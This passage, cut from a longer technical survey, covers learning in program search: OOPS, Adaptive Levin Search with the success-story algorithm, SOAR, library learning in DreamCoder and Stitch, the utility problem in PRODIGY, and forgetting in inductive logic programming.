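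Schmidhuber boosted `boostq` too, because he expected instructions that had been useful to be useful again. Without any hand-set boosts, all 73 tokens would start out equally likely. The shortest way to boost the earlier solver, `c2 boostq`, would then have a probability of 1 in 5,329, and the boost would make the Hanoi procedure only about 107 times as likely. The procedure alone would therefore be about 50 times as likely as the version with the boost. The speed-up required both an earlier solver and a designer who had made `boostq` easy to find.

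A designer with hindsight could have done even better by limiting the language to seven tokens suited to the Hanoi procedure. Schmidhuber notes that the procedure would then have a probability of about 1.2 in a million. OOPS could solve the ten-disk puzzle in less than an hour without first solving easier tasks.

There is also only one training sequence. Schmidhuber chose it after the untrained system had failed, because he wanted an example in which earlier tasks help. OOPS is deterministic, so running the same sequence again would produce the same result. Testing other sequences would show how often earlier tasks help. Even in this sequence, Schmidhuber reports that the search for the general 1^n 2^n solver did not benefit at all from the five tasks before it. OOPS had used `boostq` on the third task, but only in the long program that it later replaced.

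Schmidhuber expected that as the store grew, much of the newer code would deal with finding and using the older code. In this experiment, `c3 dec boostq` is the only clear example. It shows that a search can discover a useful change to itself. How often this would happen with less help from the designer is still unknown.

### Adaptive Levin Search

`boostq` changes probabilities for one program at a time, whereas Adaptive Levin Search changes them for all later searches. In *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997) give each position in a program its own set of token probabilities. When a program solves a task, the method adjusts the probabilities at every position the program occupies. With learning rate γ, the probability of the token used at a position rises from p to p + γ(1 − p),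 and the probability of every other token there falls from p to (1 − γ)p.

The search can overfit quickly. With nine equally likely instructions and a learning rate of 0.32, ten successes with the same instruction at a position raise its probability there from 11% to 98%. The probability of each of the other eight falls to about 0.2%, so a solution that needs one of them there becomes about 47 times less likely.

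The 1997 experiments used a maze of 23 by 23 squares with seven goals, each further from the start than the last. The agent could detect only whether the way ahead, to the left or to the right was free. It had to find goals 1 to 4 in each of the first ten rounds, goals 1 to 5 in each of the next ten, and so on up to all seven. In the first round with all seven goals, plain Levin search needed 27.8 million steps and the adaptive version 289,000. Even counting all 40 rounds, the adaptive version needed only 1.82 million steps.

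The saving is large but depends on a well-chosen learning rate. Schmidhuber and colleagues tried 95 rates and report the results for the best one. When the probabilities carried over from one set of goals to the next, only small rates worked, and with many larger ones the search failed to reach some goals.

The order of the goals also mattered. The shortest solution for goal 5 ends with an instruction to walk until blocked and then turn right, while the shortest for goal 6 ends with a jump back to an earlier instruction. After solving goal 5, the search favoured the first ending so strongly that a solution for goal 6 became harder to find. A longer solution for goal 5 ending with a jump would have prepared the search better for goal 6.

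Adaptive Levin Search keeps the changed probabilities but stores no programs that later programs can call. It also has no way to undo a bad change, whose effect fades only if later successes shift the probabilities in another direction.

### Undoing changes that have not paid off

The success-story algorithm, which the 1997 paper combines with Adaptive Levin Search, can undo changes. Before each change, it saves the probabilities it will alter and records the time and the total reward so far. At later checkpoints, it compares the average reward per step since the latest change with the average since the change before that. If the latest change has not brought a higher average, the algorithm restores the old probabilities and applies the same test to the previous change. For the oldest remaining change, it compares the average since that change with the average over the system's whole lifetime.

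Suppose a system makes change A at step 1,000, when its total reward is 10, and change B at step 2,000, when the total is 40. At step 3,000 the total is 65. The system has averaged a reward of 25 per thousand steps since B, 27.5 since A, and 21.7 since it started. The algorithm undoes B because 25 is less than 27.5, even though it is more than 21.7. It keeps A because 27.5 is more than 21.7.

The average for an early change includes everything the system earned after later changes, so the early change gets credit for later improvements. This is fair if it made them possible. But the algorithm judges each change from a single stretch of experience, so a change will look good if easy tasks happen to follow it and bad if hard ones do. To remove an old change, the algorithm must also remove all the later ones, because it can undo changes only in reverse order. It also cannot recover the time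 lost to a bad change or reverse what the system did to its surroundings in the meantime.

In the maze, this safeguard cut the total for all 40 rounds from 1.82 million steps to 873,000. At the end, 63 changes remained, compared with 996 when Adaptive Levin Search ran alone. The combined system also reached every goal at every learning rate. After goal 5, the algorithm went so long without new reward that it undid some of the changes that favoured that goal's solution. This made jumps more likely again, and the system found goal 6 sooner.

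Schmidhuber and colleagues also describe a version called incremental self-improvement, which uses many simple instructions instead of Levin search. Some of these instructions change the system's probabilities, including those of the learning instructions. The success-story algorithm treats these changes like any others and keeps only those followed by a higher rate of reward.

A small informal reimplementation, cybertronai's *ssa-bias-transfer-mazes*, had less favourable results. It replaces Levin search with gradual updates to a table of 192 numbers and sends an agent to the four corners of a 5-by-5 maze, one after another. Over ten runs, the agent reached its goal in 83% of the final trials when the algorithm could undo changes and in 70% when it could not. An agent that started afresh for each corner reached its goal every time. Each corner is easy to learn from scratch, so earlier experience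 could help little and could interfere with learning.

The reimplementation also showed that the algorithm can wrongly count the drop in reward at the start of any new task as evidence against everything the system has learned. The first few trials of every new task made the algorithm undo one change after another, so cybertronai had to let each change run for at least 200 steps before testing it. The problem is likely to be worst when tasks get steadily harder, which is also when building on earlier learning would help most.

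### Fine-tuning a language model on its own searches

When a language model generates the programs, the prior is in the model's weights, so training the model changes the search. In *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025) train a model this way in a system called SOAR, which they test on ARC puzzles. For each puzzle, the model first writes 3,000 Python programs. It then makes 3,000 attempts to repair promising ones, given their wrong outputs. SOAR takes a vote over the outputs of all 6,000 programs, giving more weight to programs that got more of the examples right, and submits the top two answers.

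The system then trains the model on these attempts. At first it solves too few puzzles to provide much training data, so it also trains on its failures. If a program should have rotated a grid but flipped it instead, it is still a correct program for flipping grids. SOAR pairs the program with the outputs it produced and treats the pair as a solved puzzle. It selects up to 50 such pairs from each original puzzle, half from the most accurate programs and half from the least accurate. It also adds up to 50 successful repairs so that the model learns to fix programs.

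SOAR solved more puzzles when it was trained on failed programs as well as correct ones. With a 14-billion-parameter model and 3,000 samples per puzzle, it solved 29.3% of the training puzzles before any training, 34.7% after training on correct programs alone, and 36.5% after training on a mixture of correct and incorrect programs.

The trained model then carries out the next search, which produces new training data. SOAR went through four rounds on 400 training puzzles and two more on the 400 test puzzles, where it could use the examples but not the answers. The share of test puzzles solved rose from 14.25% to 36.25% for the smallest model, which has 7 billion parameters, and from 26.25% to 45.5% for the largest. A vote among all five models reached 52%.

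The smallest model solved 19.9% of the test puzzles when Pourcel and colleagues trained it on its own programs from the second round, and 33% when they trained it on programs from all five models and all rounds. The other four models were larger, so the smallest was partly learning from stronger models. The pooled data also covered more rounds, so it is hard to say how much each factor contributed.

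The final scores also reflect several rounds of searching and training, whereas the original model searched only once. More searching alone would probably not have closed the gap, because the untrained 7-billion-parameter model stopped improving after about 5,200 attempts per puzzle. After one round of training, the model still outperformed the untrained version with the same computing budget, which is good evidence that the first round helped but does not cover the whole sequence.

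The gains shrank in later rounds. The programs SOAR wrote for puzzles it had solved became more alike. The variety of its programs for unsolved puzzles fell after the first round and then held steady, perhaps because of the training on failed programs. Pourcel and colleagues consider the lack of variety a likely obstacle to further progress. Adaptive Levin Search has a similar weakness, because it favours whatever has already worked.

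In SOAR, earlier programs affect later searches only through training, so only the training data and the trained weights persist. The model has no library to consult while it works on a puzzle. Each round starts from the original model and uses LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. An operator can therefore discard a bad round by deleting the added weights. Removing the influence of a single bad program is harder because its effect is spread across those weights, so the operator would have to leave it out of the data and train again. SOAR has no counterpart to the success-story algorithm's test, so the operator would have to decide whether to go back.

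## Learning a library by compressing solved programs

OOPS stores each solution whole, so a later program that needs a variation on it has to edit a copy. Suppose the toy system has solved one task with `by2 by2 dec` and another with `by2 by2 inc`. Both start by multiplying by four, so a human programmer would write one function, `by2 by2 a`, in which `a` stands for whatever comes next. This is an abstraction, a function that contains the parts several programs share and takes the parts that differ as arguments.

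Unlike a frozen solution, which has passed the test for at least one task, an abstraction such as the function `by2 by2 a` may never have solved anything by itself. A system stores it because it makes the solved programs shorter. The system also rewrites those programs to call the new function, whereas OOPS never alters a stored program.

Extracting functions automatically goes back to the early 1990s and John Koza's work on genetic programming, which evolves programs by mutating and recombining them. His automatically defined functions evolved together with the program that called them. They served only that program, so they did not build up into a library across tasks. In 2013 Eyal Dechter and colleagues applied compression to a collection of tasks. Their Exploration-Compression algorithm alternates between searching for programs and storing the expressions that recur in them. In 2018 Kevin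 Ellis and colleagues introduced EC2, which added templates with gaps for the parts that differ and a neural network to guide the search.

### When a function is worth defining

Moving repeated code into a library always makes the programs that call it shorter. If only the programs counted, the best library would contain every solution in full, and each program would be a single call. The library's own size therefore has to count too. The usual objective is to choose the library L that minimizes

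size of L + total size of the solved programs, rewritten with L.

Suppose we measure length by counting symbols, and several programs share a pattern with eight fixed symbols and one placeholder. Defining the pattern as a function adds nine symbols. Each use replaces the eight fixed symbols with the function's name and leaves the argument unchanged, so it shortens the program by seven symbols.

| Uses | Saved in the programs | Cost of the definition | Net saving |
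|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 9 | −2 |
| 2 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 21 | 9 | 12 |

Shorter patterns need more uses before they produce a net saving. Storing `by2 by2 a` takes three units and each use saves one, so the net saving starts with the fourth use. A function that uses its argument twice can produce a net saving much sooner. For example, `a + a` also takes three units to store, but calling it with a ten-symbol argument shortens a program from 21 symbols to 11.

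Counting symbols is a simplification, because some symbols are more probable than others. A system can instead measure description lengths in bits, so that a call to a frequently used function adds fewer bits than a call to a rarely used one.

### How DreamCoder builds its library

In *DreamCoder* (2021), Ellis, Wong and colleagues combine compression with a neural network. The system starts with a simple language and typically 100 to 200 training tasks, and works in cycles:

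1. **Solve tasks.** DreamCoder takes a random batch of tasks. For each task, the network uses the examples to predict which functions the solution is likely to contain. The system then tests programs in order of predicted probability until its time runs out, and keeps up to five solutions per task.
2. **Extract functions.** It rewrites the solutions in many equivalent ways and looks for the function that most reduces the total description length. It adds this function to the library and repeats the step until no further function helps.
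3. **Train the network.** Some of the training data comes from tasks the system has solved. The rest comes from invented tasks. DreamCoder assembles random programs from the library and runs them on inputs from the real tasks to get new input-output examples. It searches for the most probable solution to each invented task and trains the network to predict it.
4. **Repeat** with the larger library and the newly trained network.

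The invented tasks are necessary because 100 or 200 real ones are too few to train the network. They become more useful as the library grows. In a drawing domain, random programs in the starting language mostly drew single line segments, but after 20 cycles they drew elaborate figures made from learned parts. A better network solves more tasks, which gives the next round more programs to compress.

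Training on one solution per task also reduces duplication in the search. Most programs have many equivalents, such as the same sum with a zero added, and every new library function creates more. In a small arithmetic test by Ellis and colleagues, 31.9% of the programs sampled from a network trained on all equivalent solutions added a zero somewhere. The share was 2.5% for the same kind of network trained to predict only the best solution.

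Step 2 is difficult because programs that do similar things may share little text. Ellis and colleagues give the example of one program that doubles every number in a list and another that subtracts 1 from every number. Both loop through the list in the same way, but one computes `car l + car l` and the other `car l − 1`, where `car l` is the first element of the remaining list. These expressions cannot be passed as arguments to a shared function as they stand, because they use `l`, which exists only inside the loop. DreamCoder has to rewrite both programs so that the loop applies a separate function to each element, `z + z` in the first program and `z − 1` in the second. The loops are then identical, and DreamCoder can store the shared loop as `map`, a standard function that applies another function to every element of a list.

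DreamCoder rewrites programs by running evaluation backwards. To evaluate a function call, a computer substitutes the argument for the variable in the function's body. DreamCoder undoes up to three of these substitutions, so each rewritten program evaluates to the original and gives the same results.

Each of the two list programs has about 10^14 rewritten forms, which would take centuries to list. DreamCoder instead records the alternatives where they occur in the program. In 5 + 5, for example, each 5 can stay as it is or become a variable with the value 5. These two choices give four forms, and 40 such choices would give about a trillion. A graph with a million nodes, which takes minutes to build, can hold all 10^14 forms.

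### Functions built on earlier functions

A new function can call functions that are already in the library. An earlier version of *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from tasks on lists of numbers. The system first learned `filter`, which keeps the elements that meet a condition. It used `filter` in a function that finds the largest element, and used that function in another that finds the n-th largest. It then sorted a list by using this last function to take the largest element, the second largest and so on.

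DreamCoder found the sorting program after six cycles, in less than ten minutes of search. The program takes five function calls with the learned library and 32 in the starting language. Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would need more than 10^72 years to find the 32-call version. The starting language may allow a shorter way to sort, so this estimate does not show how long a system without a library would need.

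The stored functions seem to stay fixed. Ellis and colleagues describe each cycle as adding functions, and they describe no step that edits the body of an existing one. In this respect the functions resemble frozen subprograms, and later functions can rely on them. The objective would allow larger changes because it scores whole libraries, and the best library after 20 solved tasks may not be the best after 100. DreamCoder does rewrite the solutions with each new function. It also updates the probability of using each function, so functions that solutions rarely call become less likely to be chosen.

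### DreamCoder without its library or its network

Ellis and colleagues tested DreamCoder on new tasks in six domains: processing lists, editing text, drawing pictures in the LOGO language, building block towers, finding patterns in strings, and fitting formulas to data. In text editing, the system trained on 128 tasks and was tested on 108 others from a 2017 competition. With a ten-minute limit, it solved 3.7% of them before training and 79.6% afterwards. With an hour and eight processors per problem, it solved 84.3%, compared with 82.4% for the best competitor under the same limits. The competition supplied a hand-made library for each problem, whereas DreamCoder used a single learned library for all of them.

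The improvement in text editing combines the effects of the library and the network. To separate them, Ellis and colleagues also ran the system with one or the other removed. In LOGO drawing and tower building, the complete system solved nearly 100% of the new tasks, while neither reduced version ever solved more than 60%. The library and the network were therefore both necessary for these results. In the other four domains, the complete system did at least as well as the best alternative.

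In one string task, the system receives five phone numbers, such as (715) 967-2697, and has to write a pattern for them. The complete system found the exact pattern of three digits in brackets, a space, three digits, a hyphen and four digits. Without library learning, the system's pattern allowed any character in place of the opening bracket and the hyphen, so it also generated strings such as "?773) 726-6866". Without the network, the pattern also allowed digit groups of any length.

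Ellis and colleagues also tested versions of DreamCoder that kept solutions frozen, storing each one whole instead of extracting shared parts. They ran these versions with and without a neural network, and none beat DreamCoder in any domain. Another baseline did no learning and searched for 24 hours per task, testing up to 400 million programs. DreamCoder typically trained for about a day on 20 to 100 processors, after which its median time to solve a new task was 15 seconds.

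### Faster ways to find shared code

DreamCoder's rewriting takes too much computation when programs are long. In *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022) avoid most of this computation with Stitch, a tool that builds abstractions directly. Stitch starts with an empty pattern and fills it in piece by piece, checking at each step where the pattern still fits the solved programs.

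Their example has three short programs that contain the following expressions:

- 3 + (2 + 4) × 2
- 3 + 4 × (3 + x)
- 2 × (3 + x × (2 + 1))

All three programs contain the pattern 3 + a × b. If each symbol counts as one unit, defining this pattern takes five units and each use saves two, so using it three times saves one unit overall. The simpler pattern 3 + a takes three units to define and saves only one per use, but it fits in four places, so it also saves one unit overall. A more general pattern saves less per use but fits in more places.

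Stitch can rule out some patterns without examining them. Suppose it has reached 3 + ?, where the question mark is a part it has yet to fill in. Filling in that part never adds places where the pattern matches, and at each match an abstraction can save at most the size of the whole matching expression. The four matching expressions have 7, 7, 3 and 7 symbols, so no abstraction that completes 3 + ? can save more than 24. If Stitch has already found an abstraction that saves 30, it can discard every completion of 3 + ? at once.

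After finding the best function, Stitch rewrites the programs with it and searches again, so later functions can call earlier ones. Bowers and colleagues ran Stitch on programs DreamCoder found in its experiments. Stitch took tens of milliseconds per function and was 1,000 to 10,000 times as fast as DreamCoder, even though DreamCoder could use eight processors and Stitch only one. It also used less than a hundredth of the memory. With the same number of functions, Stitch's libraries compressed the programs at least as well as DreamCoder's in four of five domains. In the fifth, list processing, DreamCoder's libraries sometimes compressed them better.

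They then tried eight collections, each containing 250 longer programs that draw technical objects or build towers. On average, Stitch needed between a quarter of a second and 77 seconds to learn up to ten functions. DreamCoder found no functions in any of the collections, despite hours of running time and 256 gigabytes of memory. Stitch's speed depends on using an upper bound to discard hopeless patterns early. Without the bound, it had to explore 12 to 208 times as many patterns.

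Stitch did worse than DreamCoder on some lists because it compares programs as they are written. It cannot find `map` in the two list programs unless they are rewritten first. Bowers and colleagues built a version that applies one step of DreamCoder's rewriting before it searches. This version found `map` and four other standard list functions in 51 minutes, while DreamCoder took more than two and a half days to find all five.

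Similarly, 2 × 8 and 7 × 2 both double a number, but comparing their text does not show this. The babble system, which David Cao and colleagues published in 2023, lets the user supply equations such as a × b = b × a. It applies them to the programs and stores all the resulting versions in one graph, an e-graph. It then compares expressions in the graph, keeps the structure they share and turns the differences into arguments. Cao and colleagues report better compression than earlier methods in far less time.

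LILO, by Gabriel Grand and colleagues, adds a language model that proposes programs for each task alongside a conventional search. Stitch compresses the successful programs, and the language model then gives each new function a name and a written description. LILO solved more tasks than DreamCoder in text editing, drawing and reasoning about scenes.

### Choosing functions for speed and accuracy

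In scientific software, a function may be worth adding to a library even if it doesn't make programs shorter, because an expert can write a faster or more accurate version of it. *Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning* (Regehr, Briles and colleagues, 2026) presents GrowLibm, which looks for such functions and ranks the candidates by how much the software would improve if a good implementation existed.

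The main example is log((1 + x)/(1 − x)), which appears in several map projections in the PROJ cartography library. Standard functions compute it inaccurately when x is close to 0. It is also hard to find by comparing text, because some projections have the fraction upside down and others have a longer expression in place of x.

GrowLibm uses Herbie, a tool that searches for faster or more accurate versions of short numerical programs. Herbie normally tries thousands of equivalent versions of a program and keeps only the best. GrowLibm collects the discarded versions too and extracts subexpressions from them as candidate functions. If a version contains log(1 + x × y), for instance, GrowLibm extracts both that expression and the more general log(1 + z). It merges equivalent candidates and favours those that are small, occur often and are hard for Herbie to improve. It then gives Herbie the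 leading candidates and keeps the ones Herbie uses in its optimized programs.

GrowLibm only proposes functions, and a human expert implements them. Regehr and colleagues tested it on PROJ and on software for thermodynamics and spaceflight. With the new functions, programs ran up to 2.2 times as fast at the same accuracy. Two new functions raised the best accuracy Herbie could reach on one map projection from 56.0% to 93.5%. The gains were smaller when the researchers put the functions into five compiled projections. Some became up to 5% faster and more accurate, while others became more accurate but slightly slower.

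### Languages that leave programs out

Adding functions makes useful programs shorter, but a search may still find a wrong program first. Suppose a task in the toy language is to double the input, and its only example maps 1 to 2. Both `by2` and `inc` fit the example and are equally short, and storing more functions does not rule out `inc`.

Krogmeier and Madhusudan (2025), in *Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning*, include such cases in the problem they define. A domain-specific language (DSL) is a small language designed for one kind of task. They start from a set of learning problems, each with training and test examples, and ask for a language in which the shortest programs that fit the training examples also pass the test examples. If the test example above turns 5 into 10, the language must exclude `inc` as a complete program or make it longer than `by2`. Compression uses only programs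 that work, so it provides no information about which wrong programs a language should exclude or make longer.

Krogmeier and Madhusudan also avoid committing early to particular solutions. Whereas library learning first solves the tasks and then looks for shared parts in the solutions it found, they ask whether any language would give every task a suitable solution, even one that an earlier search would have missed.

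They prove that an algorithm can always settle this question for a certain class of base languages, either by constructing a suitable language or by establishing that none exists. The proof measures a program's size by the depth of its syntax tree. A table can record, for each depth, which results on the examples a candidate language can produce. In these base languages, only finitely many results are possible for any given set of examples, so the rows must eventually repeat, and a finite check can cover programs of any size.

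This guarantee does not extend to general-purpose programming languages because it requires that the memory needed to evaluate a program depend on the example and not on the program's size. The algorithms are also very complex, and Krogmeier and Madhusudan offer a definition and proofs rather than a practical tool.

### Does better compression lead to better search?

Programs with shorter descriptions are faster to find, but compression is guaranteed to shorten only the programs the system has already found. It helps with new tasks only if their solutions share parts with those programs.

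Bowers and colleagues tested whether Stitch's functions could compress programs it had not learned from. They let it learn from 80% of each collection and then used its functions to compress the other 20%. Programs for drawing nuts and bolts became 12.0 times smaller in the training set and 11.6 times smaller in the test set. For programs that build castles, both figures were about 2.6. The functions were clearly useful beyond the programs they came from. But the collections' designers had deliberately given the programs a layered structure, which favours library learning. The test programs also already existed, so the experiment did not show whether a search could find them.

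The figures suggest that it often could not. The castle programs average 189 symbols, so compression leaves about 74. Even with only two equally likely options per symbol, there would be about 2 × 10^22 programs of that length. The nuts-and-bolts programs shrink from 76 symbols to about seven. With 20 options per symbol, there are about 1.3 billion programs of that length, which a computer could test in a few days at the rate of DreamCoder's 24-hour baseline. A good compression ratio therefore helps most when it makes solutions short enough for the search to find.

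Counting symbols also ignores how much a new function enlarges the search, as the fifth token did in the toy language. Ellis and colleagues noted in 2020 that DreamCoder's network reduces this effect by making most functions unlikely on any particular task.

The LOGO and tower experiments provide stronger evidence because they counted new tasks solved. But they compared a system that learns a library with one that doesn't, and did not vary how well the library compresses while keeping everything else the same.

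A comparison between DreamCoder and EC2 comes closer to doing this. Ellis and colleagues gave both systems 20 basic programming tasks and a minimal language based on 1959 Lisp. They did not use DreamCoder's network, so the benefit had to come from the library. DreamCoder solved all 20 tasks in about five days on 64 processors, with a library of 11 functions that included `map` and other standard list functions. EC2, which has a simpler method of extracting functions, learned 14 less general functions and could not solve the harder tasks that combine two lists. The difference was small on 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, where DreamCoder solved an average of 84.3% over five runs and EC2 81.1% over three. Both experiments tested the systems on the same tasks they learned from.

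Ellis and colleagues also found that library depth, the number of layers of functions calling other functions, correlated with the number of tasks solved (r = 0.79). The correlation was weaker for the number of functions. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because solving more tasks also gives the system more programs from which to build a deeper library. The data points also come from successive cycles of the same runs, and both depth and performance tend to rise as training continues.

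LILO provides evidence that a library's usefulness depends on more than compression. Grand and colleagues found that the language model used the functions more successfully when they had names and descriptions, which show what each function does but don't make its body any shorter.

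## When a larger library helps or slows the search

Transfer occurs when what a system learned on earlier tasks improves or speeds up its performance on later ones. A solution that calls a stored function shows reuse without transfer if the search could have rebuilt that function just as quickly. Transfer can also occur without reuse, as when OOPS's Hanoi solver benefited from the 1^n 2^n solver without calling it.

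A library helps with later tasks only if they share structure with earlier ones, the library contains that structure, and the search can find it quickly. A program that runs for k steps and has probability P takes about k/P steps to find, so stored code helps if the best solution that uses it has a lower k/P than the best solution that doesn't. Schmidhuber points out that running time matters as well as probability. If stored code makes a solution a thousand times as probable but ten times as slow, the search is only a hundred times as fast.

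### Shorter programs against more choices

Schmidhuber's language of 73 tokens allows 73^7, or about 1.1 × 10^13, programs of seven tokens. Suppose a new library entry replaces four tokens of a seven-token solution with one, which shortens the solution to four tokens. The entry counts as a 74th token, so there are 74^4, or about 3.0 × 10^7, programs of that length. The search has about 370,000 times fewer candidates to test.

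Each further entry adds another token to choose from at every position, whether or not the solution uses it:

| Entries added | Candidates for a four-token solution that uses an entry | Candidates for a seven-token solution that uses none |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.1 × 10^13 |
| 1 | 3.0 × 10^7 | 1.2 × 10^13 |
| 100 | 9.0 × 10^8 | 4.6 × 10^15 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10^12 | 1.6 × 10^21 |
| 1,750 | 1.1 × 10^13 | 6.7 × 10^22 |

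At about 1,750 added entries, the gain disappears, and a seven-token solution that uses none of them takes about 6 × 10^9 times as long to find as it did without a library. If an entry shortens the solution only from seven tokens to six, the gain disappears at about 76 added entries. With 100 added entries, the average search gets shorter only if the library is useless for fewer than about one task in 420.

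These figures assume that all tokens are equally likely, but a searcher doesn't have to treat them that way. It can spend half its time on programs that use only the original 73 tokens, so that solutions without library entries take at most twice as long to find, however large the library grows. It can also learn a prior that makes most entries unlikely on any one task, as DreamCoder's neural network does. Or it can retrieve only a few promising entries for each task. If it adds ten of the 1,750 entries to the original 73 tokens, there are only 83^4, or about 4.7 × 10^7, programs of four tokens. But the shorter solution is available only if the right entry is among those ten.

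### Finding the right program in a growing store

As OOPS freezes more programs, it generally becomes harder to identify useful code among them, address it, and copy and edit it (Schmidhuber's Observation 3.7). This has little effect on the search for solutions that don't use frozen code.

An address that picks one of 1,750 equally likely programs takes about 10.8 bits, and the instruction that calls the program takes another 6.2 bits if all 73 tokens are equally likely, so a call takes about 17 bits. Writing out a three-token program takes 18.6 bits, so calling it saves only about 1.6 bits, while calling a 50-token program saves almost 300. Editing a copy takes more bits than a plain call because the new program must also specify what to change and where.

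This is why Schmidhuber expected much of the newer code to be about using the older code. For example, a newer program might keep an index of the eight most useful items. Picking one of eight takes three bits, so the search would be about 220 times as fast as one that picks from all 1,750 items, not counting the call to the index.

### The utility problem

In the 1980s, researchers found a similar trade-off in planners that learn from their own searches. One of them, PRODIGY, used a form of search adaptation: it learned control rules for preferring or rejecting options in a given situation. These rules reduce the number of options, but the planner has to keep checking whether each rule applies. If a check takes two milliseconds and the planner makes it 1,000 times per problem, a rule that shortens the search by one second makes the planner a second slower overall.

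In *Acquiring effective search control rules*, Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987) state that a rule is useful only if it saves more time in total than the system spends checking it. Steven Minton's book on PRODIGY followed in 1988, and the danger that learned knowledge makes a system slower became known as the utility problem.

PRODIGY estimated how much time each rule saved, measured how much time it added, and discarded rules that added more than they saved. According to Zito-Wolf's review of Minton's book (*Book Review*, 1991), it typically kept only about 20% of the rules it generated. With these rules, PRODIGY was two to three times as fast on random problems in block stacking, robot navigation and job scheduling. This speed-up, which depended on discarding the bad rules, was close to that from hand-written rules.

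PRODIGY's estimates could still be badly wrong. Gratch and DeJong (1992), in *COMPOSER*, found that its learned rules could make the planner up to ten times slower than without them. PRODIGY estimated a rule's savings from a single example and treated rules as independent. If two rules eliminate the same option, for instance, PRODIGY credits each with the full saving, even though the planner saves that time only once and has to check both rules.

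Gratch and DeJong's system, COMPOSER, tests a candidate rule without letting it influence the search. It records which parts of the search the rule would have avoided and compares the time spent on those parts with the time spent checking the rule. It adopts the rule only if the average saving is positive at a confidence level of about 90%. It then collects new statistics for the other candidates, because their value may depend on the rule just added.

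The experiments compared COMPOSER with PRODIGY's method and three others in three domains, using 100 training problems and 100 test problems in each of eight trials. COMPOSER produced the fastest planner in every domain. In one domain, where PRODIGY's method had slowed the planner down, COMPOSER did best by adopting no rules. However, a more cautious method with stricter statistical guarantees adopted no rules in any domain within the 100 training problems, so it could not speed up the planner.

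Recognizing useful rules without testing them would save work. According to *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works*, PRODIGY's success depends on finding nonrecursive explanations of its own behaviour, in which no step relies on another instance of itself. Gratch and DeJong tested a version of PRODIGY that kept only rules from such explanations, and their results cast doubt on this criterion.

Stored knowledge can also lead to worse solutions. Tambe and Rosenbloom's *On the Masking Effect* describes how a system that has a stored answer may miss a better one that it would have found by searching from scratch. This would look like a success if only search time were measured.

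### Forgetting in inductive logic programming

In *Forgetting to Learn Logic Programs*, Cropper (2019) tested what happens when a library grows to thousands of programs. The paper uses inductive logic programming, which searches for sets of logical rules that fit given examples. One such rule is that A is a grandparent of B if A is a parent of some C and C is a parent of B. The learner builds each rule by filling in a template with names such as "parent", and each stored program adds at least one more name to choose from.

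With m templates, p names and at most j conditions per rule, there are at most (m · p^(j+1))^n programs of n rules. For example, four templates, ten names and up to two conditions allow 6.4 × 10^10 programs of three rules. Suppose the learner then stores a one-rule program, which adds an eleventh name. If the next solution can use it in place of one of its three rules, the number of candidates falls to 2.8 × 10^7. If not, the number rises to 1.5 × 10^11. A larger library also makes a wrong program more likely to fit the examples by chance. Under the formula Cropper uses, doubling the number of names adds about 62 to the number of examples that guarantees an error of at most 10% for a three-rule program.

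Cropper's system, Forgetgol, receives all its tasks at once. It tries to solve each with a single rule, stores the successful programs, and then tries the remaining tasks with two rules, then three, and so on. It builds on Metagol_DF, which saved every program it learned. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2021) identifies this as a problem because too much irrelevant knowledge harms learning. Forgetgol can also forget a program by removing the program's name from the list that new programs may use. It keeps the code, so older programs that call it still work.

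Forgetgol decides what to forget in one of two ways. The first expands the stored programs into their full definitions and removes duplicates. The second estimates from past use how likely a program is to be useful again, and forgets it if keeping it would make the expected search longer. Cropper compared both with a version that kept every program, on sets of 2,000 to 20,000 tasks with one example each. For each task, the learner had 60 seconds at each program length, up to six rules. Cropper repeated every experiment five times.

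In one domain, a robot had to move itself and a ball around a six-by-six grid. A learner without a library did no better with more tasks, while all the versions with a library improved. The version that remembered everything got worse after 8,000 tasks, but by less than one percentage point, although Cropper had expected it to get much worse as its library grew. It could almost always reuse an earlier program, so it rarely needed to find more than two rules. Removing duplicates still made learning about twice as fast at 20,000 tasks.

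The other domain involved building Lego structures on a row of six positions. Here the version that kept everything got much worse after 12,000 tasks and solved only about 80% of 20,000. The version that removed duplicates solved all of them and learned about three times as fast. In both domains, the method based on past use did no better than keeping everything, because it rarely removed anything. Cropper attributes this to the method's estimate of search time, which depends mostly on the length of the target program.

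The Lego results are strong evidence that a library can get too large, but they mainly show the harm of storing duplicates, which add choices without making any solution shorter. They are less informative about how to recognize a unique program that will never be useful again. Cropper also proves that finding the smallest sufficient library is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. The experiments covered only two domains and one learner, and did not test whether the learned programs gave correct answers on new examples.

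### Should earlier tasks help at all?

A library would almost never help if every program were equally likely to be the next solution. A seven-token program in Schmidhuber's language takes about 43 bits to describe, so there are about 2^43 of them. At most 2^33 of these can have 33-bit descriptions, so a library can save ten bits for no more than about one program in a thousand. David Wolpert and William Macready published a similar result about search methods in 1997. Their "no free lunch" theorems show that no method does better than another when averaged over all possible problems.

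Schmidhuber replies that these results apply to problems drawn independently and uniformly from a finite set, and problems very rarely arise that way. There is no uniform distribution over infinitely many problems, such as one for each integer. Most possible strings are random, but computing random objects is much harder than computing regular ones. He also argues that nearly all of computer science deals with a small number of unusual problems that have regularities to exploit.

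This is a good answer to the claim that transfer is impossible in general, but it does not show that a particular library will help with the next task. Schmidhuber says that earlier work is useful for all interesting problems to the extent that being interesting implies being related to what is already known, which comes close to assuming what he needs to show. He also says that OOPS will at least do little harm when tasks are unrelated, but he does not count the time spent on the earlier tasks.

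### Related tasks in the wrong order

Closely related tasks can produce no transfer if they arrive in the wrong order. Suppose task A has a four-token solution, and the seven-token solution to task B contains the same four tokens. If A comes first, the search needs up to 2.8 × 10^7 candidates for A and, with A's solution in the library, 3.0 × 10^7 for B, or about 5.8 × 10^7 in total. If B comes first, the search needs up to 1.1 × 10^13 candidates for B, about 190,000 times the total for the other order, and a system that stores solutions whole gets no help with A afterwards.

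An unnecessary task can slow the search even more. If an unrelated task with an eight-token solution comes before B in the sequence, solving that task alone takes 73 times as many candidates as solving B directly.

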